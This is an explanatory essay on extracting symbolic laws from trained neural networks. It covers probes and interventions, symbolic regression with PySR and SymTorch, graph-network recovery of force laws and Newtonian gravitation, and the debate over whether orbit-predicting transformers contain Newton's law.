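# Can world models in neural networks be extracted as verifiable symbolic laws?

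## What would it mean to extract a world model as a symbolic law?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through long chains of simple arithmetic. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many networks are trained only to predict something, such as the next word of a text, the next move of a board game or the next position of a planet. A network that predicts well may have learned only surface patterns in its examples, or it may also have learned a model of whatever produced them, such as the layout of the board or the forces between the planets. If it has learned such a model, researchers would like to extract it, write it down as a symbolic law and check the result. A symbolic law is an equation, a program or a set of rules that is short enough to read and exact enough to compute with.

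Newton's law of gravitation is an example of a symbolic law. It gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula applies to every pair of bodies, including pairs nobody has measured. In their survey *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Newton's laws as world models in compact symbolic form and ask whether learned models should end up in that form too, with the neural network serving as a scaffold.

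Scientists want such laws because a readable law carries over to new problems. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from geometric patterns in their orbits, while Newton's mechanics yielded the same orbits and also applied to problems unrelated to orbits. AI safety researchers want such laws to help control AI systems. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose letting networks do the learning, then converting what they have learned into ordinary code that a computer can formally verify, meaning prove that it meets a stated requirement. They expect the code to perform as well as the network because, they argue, networks are better at discovering algorithms but have no special advantage in running them. This forecast depends on the conversion being possible. *Opening the AI black box* (2024), which describes a method for turning trained networks into programs,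 names provably safe AI as its ultimate goal.

### Weights, activations and ways of looking inside

Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple bent or curved function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers a network computes along the way are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the input.

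Training by prediction starts from random weights. The network receives part of an example and guesses what follows, and a training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess less wrong. Repeated over millions of examples, this produces good predictions. The procedure reduces only prediction error, so any world model that forms inside the network is a by-product.

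Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a new task, often with few examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use it as a test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* A few examples leave most answers open, so how the network answers the rest gives evidence of what it carried over from its earlier training. But fine-tuning also changes the weights, so this evidence reflects how the network adapts as well as what it contained beforehand.

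A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can recover the position of a piece on a board, the activations carry information about that position, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, one could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word.

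To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing activations and checking whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In one early case, a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had a single neuron whose activation tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. A common variant copies activations from one run into another. A researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is", stores the activations, then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is" and replaces one component's activations with the stored ones. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information that the answer depends on.

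### States and the rules that change them

The state of a situation is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. Vafa and colleagues represent a world model as a state space Φ, the set of all possible states, and a map φ from each input x to the state φ(x) it leads to. In their planetary example, an input is a sequence of observed positions, and the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A task fits the world model if its correct output y depends on the input only through the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g. Two inputs that lead to the same state must therefore have the same correct output.

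This definition leaves out how one state turns into the next. The missing piece is a transition rule, which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, write as a function δ that takes a state and a move and returns a new state. One of the test cases from 2025 is small enough to write out in full. A walker stands on a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and can step right, step left or stay. The state is the walker's position, s. The transition rule is

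δ(s, right) = s + 1,  δ(s, left) = s − 1,  δ(s, stay) = s,

with no step left from position 1 and no step right from position 5. The histories "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position 2, and from there on nothing about the past matters. A hundred moves boil down to one number, and the rule that updates this number is already a symbolic law.

Everything so far describes the walker's world. From here on, a network has a world model if it contains an internal record of the world's state and the rules by which that state changes. The field uses the term more loosely. Chu and colleagues point out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it helps an agent score higher.

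*What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers criteria for the first half of this, the record of the state. A simple function, such as a linear one, must recover the state from the activations. No equally simple function may recover it from the raw input, because the state would then already be easy to read from the data. The state must also not be readable directly from the output, because the task would then have forced the network to represent it. Simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so finding a map of the world in a language model with a probe does not by itself show that the network computed the map. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work, so their criteria do not test for δ.

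Good predictions do not show that a model meets these criteria. A program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but Li and colleagues see little sense in saying that such a program has a model of the game. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues described a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a player that picks a column at random, with no knowledge of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full.

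### Three things a formula might describe

A formula called the law inside a network might describe the world that produced the data, the network's input-output function, or the computation the network uses to get from input to output.

Suppose the world is y = sin x, and a ReLU network learns from examples with x between 0 and 1. Within that range, the formula x − x³/6 fits the network well. At x = 0.5, for example, the sine is 0.4794 and the formula gives 0.4792. Outside the range, the sine, the formula and the network diverge from one another. The last column of the table shows an idealised network that follows the sine exactly up to x = 1 and then continues in a straight line with its slope at that point, about 0.54.

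| x | The world, sin x | The formula, x − x³/6 | Idealised ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4794 | 0.4792 | 0.4794 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.5 | 1.92 |

The straight line idealises how real ReLU networks extrapolate. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved that every standard ReLU network approaches a straight line far from its training data, and that networks built on tanh, an S-shaped function, level off to a constant. When they trained networks on a sine curve, both kinds matched the training points and neither continued the wave. ReLU networks also straighten out soon after the training range ends. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside that range, and every fit was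 nearly perfect (R² above 0.99). A real network's slope would differ somewhat from 0.54, but its prediction at x = 3 would still be far from both the sine and the formula.

Even between 0 and 1, where its values are right, the formula also fails to describe how the network computes them. A ReLU network multiplies its input by weights, adds, and replaces negative numbers with zero. No step multiplies x by itself, so nothing in the network corresponds to x³. With one hidden layer, it approximates the sine by adding up many bent lines. A tanh network trained on the same examples adds up S-curves instead, and x − x³/6 would fit both. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They reserve the term explanatory faithfulness for a description whose intermediate steps match the network's own. Between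 0 and 1, x − x³/6 has a good deal of behavioural faithfulness but no explanatory faithfulness. Symbolic regression, a search for a simple formula that fits given data, can return such a post-hoc fit whenever it is given only inputs and outputs.

It is easy to get a perfectly faithful formula for a network by writing out all its weights. For a network the size of the one Ziyin and colleagues trained, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, the formula would contain more than a thousand numbers. For a language model, it would be an extremely long composite function, which Millière and Buckner dismiss as useless for explaining anything the model does. Extraction is difficult because the formula must be both short and faithful.

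Which of the three things a formula should describe depends on who will use it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about a simpler kind of explanation, scores that divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. An applicant refused a loan needs to know what the bank's model responds to, whether or not it is sensible. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a cancer drug cares about the genes and hardly at all about the particular model. In the paper's experiments, one scoring method served the applicant better, and another recovered more of the true genes. Similarly, an extracted law should include the network's errors if it is meant for an auditor, but not if it is meant for a physicist.

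Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even when a network is accurate, a formula can describe it faithfully and still be wrong about the world. One of their examples is a set of networks that detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but a faithful explanation of them would have included the markers that label the left and right side of the picture. Researchers confirmed that the networks relied on these markers by swapping them between an infected and a healthy patient's X-rays, which shifted the prediction much more than swapping randomly chosen patches of the same size. The markers indicated where an image came from, and the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.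 Oh and Jin also claim that even a network that agreed with the world on every possible input could arrive at its answers by a different route. A formula for its inner workings would then be true of the network but wrong about the mechanism in the world. That seems right, and it means that a law extracted from a network is, for science, a hypothesis that needs evidence from outside the network.

### Three grades of verification

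"Verifiable" can mean that someone has tested a law on new inputs, tested it by intervention, or proved it. In each case, it also matters which of the three things they checked the law against.

Testing on new inputs is the easiest check, but its value depends on where the inputs come from. The formula x − x³/6 would pass a million new tests between 0 and 1, with errors of at most 0.0084. A single test at x = 3 would show that it is wrong, both as a law of the world and as a description of the network. Tests outside the training range (out-of-distribution tests) are therefore more informative than further tests inside it. But they compare only outputs, so they cannot distinguish between two computations that give the same answers.

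Intervening on a network can test whether its computation follows a law. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) studies a network that takes recordings of a person walking, with 53 markers on the body, and predicts the radar signal the walk would produce. The motion and the signal are related by the Doppler law f = 2v/λ, where f is the frequency shift, v is the speed towards or away from the radar, and λ is the radar's wavelength. Neither f nor v appears in the training data. The researchers altered the recordings by scaling every marker's speed along the line to the radar by a common factor, leaving sideways motion unchanged, and measured how closely the predicted frequencies followed the law. Then they copied activations from the altered runs into the original ones, a few components at a time. Half of the network's 18 components were enough to recover 91% of the agreement with the law.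 This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, but the researchers knew the law in advance and tested for it, which is easier than finding an unknown one. They also note that a different family of alterations might pick out different components.

A proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody tried. For the sine example, two proofs are easy. The first compares the formula with the world, using a standard result about series to show that x − x³/6 differs from sin x by at most x⁵/120 for every x between 0 and 1. The second compares the formula with the network. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of 512 neurons is a chain of at most 513 straight segments. On each segment, the gap between line and formula is largest at one of the two ends or at a single point in between, so about 1,500 small calculations bound the error over the whole interval.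 This bound would not cover x = 3, and it would not show how the network computes its outputs. Proof is a stronger grade than intervention for outputs because it covers the whole range, but it can't replace intervention for questions about mechanism. The number of segments can also grow very quickly as networks gain inputs and layers, so proof methods for larger networks have to avoid checking them one by one.

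## How is a trained network turned into an equation?

When researchers don't know what form a formula should take, they can search for one by symbolic regression. This method looks for both the form and the constants, whereas ordinary curve fitting starts with a fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only the constants.

### How the search works

PySR is an open-source program for such searches, written by the researcher Miles Cranmer. Its documentation includes a toy problem with 100 data points. Each point has five input variables, x₀ to x₄, and an output that follows the formula y = 2.5382 cos x₃ + x₀² − 0.5. The program has to find the formula from only the numbers and a list of permitted operators (addition, multiplication, cosine, sine, exponential and reciprocal).

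PySR stores each candidate as an expression tree. Each operator is a node that branches to its inputs, and the branches end in nodes for variables or constants. The tree for the toy formula has ten nodes: two additions, two multiplications, a cosine, two constants, x₃ once and x₀ twice. A formula's complexity is its number of nodes, although users can make some operators count for more.

Exhaustive search is out of the question. With six operators, five variables and a placeholder for constants, there are about 62 billion strings of ten symbols. Many are not valid formulas, but each valid one still needs values for its constants. Nor can the program improve a formula's structure by small shifts, as training improves weights, because replacing a plus with a times is a jump. PySR therefore uses a genetic algorithm, which Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, summarise roughly as follows:

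1. The program starts with several separate populations of formulas.
2. In each population it draws a few formulas at random, usually two, and compares their fitness, a mixture of accuracy and simplicity. The fittest wins with a set probability; otherwise the next fittest gets the same chance.
3. It copies the winner and mutates the copy by changing, adding or removing a node. Alternatively, it recombines the winner with the next fittest formula by swapping branches between their trees. It may reject the result if the fitness is poor.
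4. After a set number of these tournaments it simplifies formulas, turning x + x + x into 3x, for example, and tunes their constants.
5. From time to time, formulas migrate from one population to another.

In the toy problem, a mutation might turn sin x₃ into cos x₃, and a recombination might join a formula containing the cosine term to one containing x₀².

Throughout the search, PySR keeps a list of the most accurate formula found at each complexity. Longer formulas usually fit at least slightly better, so accuracy alone can't decide between them. The program scores each formula on the list by how far the logarithm of the error falls for each unit of added complexity:

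score = −ln(error / previous error) / (complexity − previous complexity)

The table shows part of such a list from *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020), which used an older program, Eureqa, with the same kind of score. The formulas describe one number inside a network trained on simulated particles that attract each other with a force proportional to 1/r. Here r is the distance between two particles, Δx and Δy are its horizontal and vertical parts, and m₂ is the mass of the particle doing the pulling. The scores follow from the errors in the list.

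| Complexity | Best formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −34.8Δx/r² | 31.17 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −15.6m₂Δx/r² | 7.93 | 0.68 |
| 12 | (Δy − 15.6m₂Δx)/r² | 6.96 | 0.07 |
| 14 | (10.7Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 2.48 | 0.52 |
| 16 | (4.59m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 18 | (4.55m₂Δy − 15.5m₂Δx)/r² − 0.238 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The error drops to about a fifth of its value between complexity 14 and 16, and barely changes after that. The rule picks the formula at complexity 16, which has the right form.

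Choosing the formula with the highest score doesn't always work so well. In the corresponding list for a 1/r² force, the highest score (0.44) goes to −142m₂Δy/r³, which leaves out the horizontal direction. A fuller formula with almost nine times less error scores 0.42. The choice also depends partly on a setting in PySR. By default, PySR considers only formulas whose error is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate one, so here it would choose the fuller formula.

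### From data to the parts of a network

In symbolic distillation, a researcher runs a trained network on sample inputs, records what goes into one of its parts and what comes out, and searches for a formula that links the two. The researcher can then replace the part with the formula and test how well the network still works.

One reason to train a network first is to shrink the search for a formula. Suppose an output z depends on a hundred items through z = f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), and there are a billion candidate formulas for f and a billion for g. Searching for both at once means considering 10¹⁸ pairs. If a network has one part that computes g and another that computes f, ordinary training fits both, and each formula can then be searched for separately, with two billion candidates in all. When Cranmer and colleagues ran Eureqa directly on simulations of several particles, it returned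 formulas that fitted badly and made no physical sense.

This saving is available only if the network has separate parts for f and g, which in practice means someone designed it that way.

### Forces between simulated particles

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats particles as points and their interactions as links between them. For each pair of particles, a subnetwork called the edge part uses the properties of both to compute a message, which is a list of numbers. The network adds up all the messages that arrive at a particle. A second subnetwork, the node part, uses this sum and the particle's own properties to compute an acceleration. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure: forces act between pairs, they add up to a net force, and the net force divided by the mass gives the acceleration. But training compared only the accelerations with the simulation, so it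 did not directly require the messages to be forces.

An earlier paper, *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), had already recovered simulated gravity and spring forces in this way. In 2020 the group compared several ways of keeping the messages compact. A standard version had 100 numbers in each message and no restriction. A "bottleneck" version had only two or three, one for each dimension of the space. A third version kept all 100 numbers but added a penalty to the prediction error, 0.01 times the average absolute size of the messages, so that training pushes numbers that don't help prediction towards zero. A fourth version pulled the messages towards random noise unless they carried useful information.

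The main comparison covered eight systems: four kinds of force, each in two and three dimensions. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law for all eight from the bottleneck network, six from the network with the size penalty, four from the noise version, and none from the standard network. Yet the standard network predicted about as well as the bottleneck and size-penalty networks, and better than the noise version. On springs in two dimensions, its test error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the bottleneck, 0.045 with the size penalty, and 1.7 for the noise version. An accurate network can therefore contain the information needed for a law even if this method can't extract the law from any single part of it.

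The researchers also made the search easier by replacing raw positions with Δx, Δy and r, and by including an "if" operator. The formula for one force needed the "if" because that force switches off at short distances. The kind of law they extracted also depended on the network's architecture. On the same simulations, a network built to add up energies instead of messages yielded potential energies, such as 0.0019q₁q₂/r for two charges q₁ and q₂.

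### Why messages are forces only up to a linear transformation

Even in the successful cases, a message was a mixture of the components of the force. To see why, call the true forces on a particle f₁, …, fₙ, and leave mass aside, so that the node part only has to output their sum. If every message equals the corresponding force, the node part can pass the sum on unchanged. Now multiply every message by the same invertible matrix A. The sum becomes

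Af₁ + … + Afₙ = A(f₁ + … + fₙ),

and the node part can multiply by A⁻¹ to get the net force back. The predictions are identical, so the data give no reason to prefer one version to the other. If A is a quarter turn, for instance, the first number in each message holds a vertical force instead of a horizontal one.

The argument also runs the other way. Call the messages e₁, …, eₙ and the node part's function N, and assume that the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles. With two neighbours, N(e₁ + e₂) = f₁ + f₂. With one neighbour, N(e₁) = f₁, and likewise N(e₂) = f₂. It follows that

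N(e₁ + e₂) = N(e₁) + N(e₂).

Any continuous function with this property is multiplication by a matrix. If messages have as many components as forces, and the forces can point in any direction, the matrix is invertible, so each message is a linear transformation of the force. If messages have 100 components, the matrix turns 100 numbers into two or three, so it has no inverse. Messages can then contain a great deal that the matrix sends to zero, which would explain why messages in the standard network bore almost no linear relation to the forces.

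For springs with a natural length of 1, one message component came out as

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025.

Apart from small errors in the constants, this is (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(r − 1)/r, a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical spring forces.

The matrix can also depend on the receiving particle, because the node part has access to that particle's properties. The edge part may divide each force by the receiver's mass m₁, or it may leave the division to the node part. Tan and colleagues, who repeated the experiment, point out that the two are mathematically equivalent. Their formulas for forces that depend on mass omit m₁, so they describe accelerations and could be mistaken for force laws. This is a small example of the wider problem that rival formulas can describe the same network.

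### A new formula for dark matter

Cranmer and colleagues already knew the laws behind their simulated forces, but they also tried a problem with no known exact formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they tried to use the properties of a halo and its neighbours to predict how much denser than average the halo's surroundings are. The data came from a simulated universe with 215,854 halos.

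After training with the size penalty, only one of the 100 message components still varied noticeably. Symbolic regression on the two parts of the network gave

δ = C₁ + S/(C₂ + C₃M), with S = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇),

where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are the mass and distance of neighbour j, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. Its average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula designed by hand that added up the mass within a fixed radius. The new formula has more constants to adjust (seven instead of three). The fitted exponent C₇ is about 20, which makes a neighbour's influence fall off so steeply that the formula, too, has something close to a fixed radius.

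The researchers then ran an out-of-distribution test by removing the densest fifth of the halos, training a new network on the rest and extracting a formula of the same form. The network was more accurate on the training halos, with an average error of 0.063 against 0.081 for the formula. On the excluded dense halos, the network's error rose to 0.142 and the formula's only to 0.089. This is good evidence that the formula captures something about the simulated universe. It is also evidence that the formula does not describe the network, because the gap between their errors means that their predictions for the dense halos differed by at least 0.05 on average. Part of this difference is deliberate, because after finding the form, the researchers refitted its constants to the simulation rather than to the network.

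### Gravitation from thirty years of orbits

*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to the solar system. The data were the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons), taken from NASA's Horizons service at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The first 30 years were used for training and the last three for validation. Horizons computes positions from a model of gravity fitted to observations, so the data were cleaner than telescope measurements would be.

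The review *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes the result as correctly inferring the force law the network had implicitly learned. That is accurate, but the network could learn only certain kinds of force law. Its designers built in Newton's third law by making the messages between any two bodies exact negatives of each other. They built in the second law by replacing the node part with a division of each body's summed messages by an adjustable number for that body, which plays the role of mass. The network received only the displacements between bodies, not their absolute positions, and random rotations during training taught it that direction in space makes no difference. It also used the logarithm of distance, which helps when distances range from a moon's orbit to Neptune's.

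These choices removed most of the freedom that the matrix A had left in the earlier experiment. Because the last step was always division by mass, the messages had to be forces, up to a common scale that the designers set by giving the Sun a mass of 1. If the rotational symmetry holds exactly, the force must also lie along the line between the two bodies. The remaining unknown was how the force's strength depends on the two masses and the distance between them.

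The search used the learned masses, the displacement **r** from one body to the other and the distance r as inputs, and addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as operators. Newton's law, F = −Gm₁m₂**r**/r³, scored highest of the more than 100 million formulas tested. Dividing the displacement by r³ leaves a strength proportional to 1/r². The masses were not in the data, and the network's estimates of them were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge part of the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The remaining errors were largest for bodies that barely pull on others, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity.

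The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network did. The network's orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months. Over the three validation years, the formula with refitted masses did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

### SymTorch

The SymTorch software package automates distillation for networks built in PyTorch, a common programming framework. It records the inputs and outputs of a chosen part of the network, uses PySR to fit one formula to each output, and can replace that part with the formulas while the rest of the network continues training. Tan and colleagues tested it on several kinds of network.

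#### Force laws again

The first test repeated the 2020 work in two dimensions with four forces. It added a version that starts with 100 numbers per message and removes those that vary least during training. The table compares the two studies only roughly, because the earlier one counted whole systems and the later one counted individual message components. The later study also accepted formulas with a small extra constant or with one of the two directions missing.

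| Restriction on messages | Cranmer and colleagues: correct laws, out of 8 | Tan and colleagues: correct forms, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| As many numbers as dimensions | 8 | 8 |
| Size penalty | 6 | 6 |
| Pull towards noise | 4 | 4 |
| Gradual removal | not tested | 8 |

Tan and colleagues say that gradual removal does not require knowing the number of dimensions in advance. But they describe continuing the removal until the messages match the dimensions of the system, which seems to require that number. They also added 0.01 to r before the search because the simulator's equations did, and someone looking for an unknown law would not have had that information.

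#### Solutions of differential equations

Physics-informed networks learn from data and are penalized for violating a differential equation that the designers already know. Tan and colleagues trained three of these networks on ten data points each, then distilled each whole network into an equation.

| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | sin(πx) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
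| Wave | sin(πx) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Damped oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.100) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The first two are very close. The third misses the phase shift of 0.100 and partly compensates with a frequency that is 1.4% too low. In each case the operators included the functions that appear in the solution, and the researchers added cosine only for the two systems that needed it. The governing equation was part of the training, so the search found solutions to known laws, along with the unknown heat and wave constants, rather than the laws themselves.

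#### Chaos in disguise

The Lorenz system consists of three equations whose solutions trace a chaotic path with two lobes. Tan and colleagues used a random linear map to mix its three variables into ten observed ones. Their network compressed the ten numbers linearly to three, predicted how these change, and expanded the result back to ten. They then distilled the part that predicts the changes into equations, using addition, subtraction and multiplication.

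The resulting formulas reproduce the two lobes but look nothing like Lorenz's equations. Some difference is inevitable, because the network can learn any three linear mixtures as its variables, just as the graph network can learn any matrix A. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Lorenz's equations multiply at most two variables together, and a linear change of variables preserves that limit. One extracted formula contains the product (x₁ + 0.53)(0.01x₂² − 16.31), which multiplies three. The formulas therefore only approximate the Lorenz system, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge when they attribute part of the difference to the network's errors.

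The network had about half the squared error of the formulas (8.2 against 15.7) on the later half of the trajectory that supplied the training data. But the formulas were far more accurate on 200 trajectories with other starting points. As in the dark matter case, the formulas' predictions there differed from the network's and were better.

#### Formulas around a single input

SymTorch can also search for a formula that holds only near one chosen input. LIME, a widely used method, fits a linear function there instead. On eight standard datasets, SymTorch's formulas usually matched the network's outputs more closely than LIME did. But for a network predicting California house prices, the formulas at three of the five inputs tested did worse than a constant would have.

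#### Arithmetic in a language model

Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, to count the ones in strings of six binary digits, and to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. They ran symbolic regression on the numbers in the questions and the answers. Except for counting, the correct formula appeared in the list of candidates, but the scoring rule preferred another. For multiplication it chose

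x₁(x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

The extra term is tiny unless the sine of x₀ is near 0.053. Such terms look more like a post-hoc fit to a few wrong answers than like systematic errors of the model, which is how Tan and colleagues interpret them. The fit took this form because sine was among the permitted operators. The experiment did not examine the model's internals, so it gives no reason to think that the model computes the sine of a three-digit number. The suggested link between the counting failure and known theoretical limits of such models is also weak, since those limits concern strings of any length and these strings had six digits.

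#### Replacing layers with formulas

In their last experiment, Tan and colleagues tested whether formulas could reduce the compute needed to run a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has 28 layers, each with a block that expands 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and shrinks them back. That is far too many variables for symbolic regression, so they compressed the block's input to the 32 directions in which it varies most and its output to 8, and then searched for 8 formulas in 32 variables.

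They measured the damage as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The unmodified model scores 10.8. The table gives the increase when formulas replace the blocks, when the blocks are left out, and when the original blocks stay in place behind the same compression.

| Blocks changed | Formulas | Left out | Compression only | Gain in speed with formulas |
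|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 2.96 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 | 10.06 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 58.73 | 28.8% |

Replacing seven blocks also reduced memory use by 18.7%. Replacing blocks with formulas always worked better than omitting them, so the formulas capture part of what the blocks compute. Tan and colleagues attribute nearly all the performance loss to the compression, which fits the figures for up to three blocks. When more blocks are replaced, the formulas perform better than the blocks they imitate, so they can't be reproducing those blocks closely.

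The researchers chose the blocks that were easiest to replace. Replacing the block in the model's second layer alone raised perplexity by almost 2,000, compared with 4.8 for compression. They claim that with one to seven blocks replaced, no comparable open model is both faster and more accurate, but their measurements support this only up to four. With five replaced, Qwen matches the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.2) but processes 5,302 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second to Llama's 6,048. With six or seven, it is slower than Llama and has higher perplexity.

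### When built-in assumptions are a problem

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result required assuming Newton's second and third laws and the symmetry of space. A sceptic might therefore say that these methods find laws because their designers put most of the law in. Lemos and colleagues respond that nobody discovers a theory without assumptions, since equations of motion need concepts of space and time, and a force law needs a framework such as classical mechanics. Newton stated the laws of motion first and worked out gravitation within them.

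The reply is persuasive as long as the assumptions don't determine the answer. In the 2020 experiments, the same architecture and operators produced a 1/r law, a 1/r² law or a spring law depending on the data. The reply is less persuasive when designers adjust the variables or operators to fit an answer they already know, as with the 0.01 added to r. The dark-matter formula is better evidence of discovery, because there was no exact answer to copy and the densest halos served as an independent check.

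But this defence applies to scientists, who can design a network to suit their problem. Someone studying what an existing network has learned must accept its architecture. Tan and colleagues warn that without suitable constraints a network may spread one function over many components, so that distilling any one of them yields nothing meaningful. Most networks trained only to predict have no part reserved for forces. The transformers that Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted accurately but did not yield Newton's law.

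## Does a network that predicts physical motion contain the law behind it?

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from as many earlier items as its context allows. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether a transformer that predicts orbits well contains Newton's law of gravitation, and about how to tell.

Vafa and colleagues started the dispute with a transformer of 109 million weights. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and one to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the star's. The network received each coordinate as a token for one of 7,000 bins, which divide the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance between the Earth and the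 Sun) into steps of about 0.014 AU.

After training on 20 billion tokens, the network predicted positions in unseen systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. Its squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

### The inductive bias probe

A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when it has too few examples to determine most answers. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network with a model of the world's state should use that state to predict the answers that the examples in a new task don't determine.

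One example is the walker on a line of five positions, whose state is its position. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a trained network on 100 sequences of moves, each paired with the label of the position it led to. They then recorded the labels the network gave to other sequences. They repeated this 100 times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels. If the network uses the walker's position, two sequences that end in the same place should nearly always get the same label, and two that end in different places should often get different ones.

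Two scores measure these tendencies, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The legal moves depend only on whether the walker is at an end of the line. All the networks were worse at separating positions that allow the same moves, such as 2 and 3, and the same pattern appeared in Othello.

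Planets have continuous states, so exact matches are rare. Here each of the 100 tasks was a random linear function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, with 100 examples to learn from. For two inputs x and x′, the researchers measured how closely the fine-tuned networks' predictions agreed across tasks:

I(x, x′) = −average over tasks D of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²,

where m_D is the network after fine-tuning on task D. They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that learned the same tasks from the true state. If the network generalised as the oracle did, the two values would match. They did not. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

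This result depends partly on which variables describe the state. The walker's scores depend only on whether two states are equal, but the orbit score depends on how similar they are in mass, position and velocity. A network could instead encode the same information as the size, shape and orientation of an ellipse, plus the planet's place on it. States that are close in one description may not be close in the other, so such a network could score badly even though it has the same information.

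### Five samples, five formulas

Vafa and colleagues also tested for force directly. They fine-tuned the network on our solar system, giving it the true force vectors for 1% of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used the strength of the force in 9,000 systems of one star and one planet, plus two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They then ran PySR on five random samples of 1,000 predictions to search for a formula linking the network's predictions to the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r.

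| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance r. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network with fixed weights. A simpler reading is that the network's predictions follow no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r, so the search fitted chance features of each sample.

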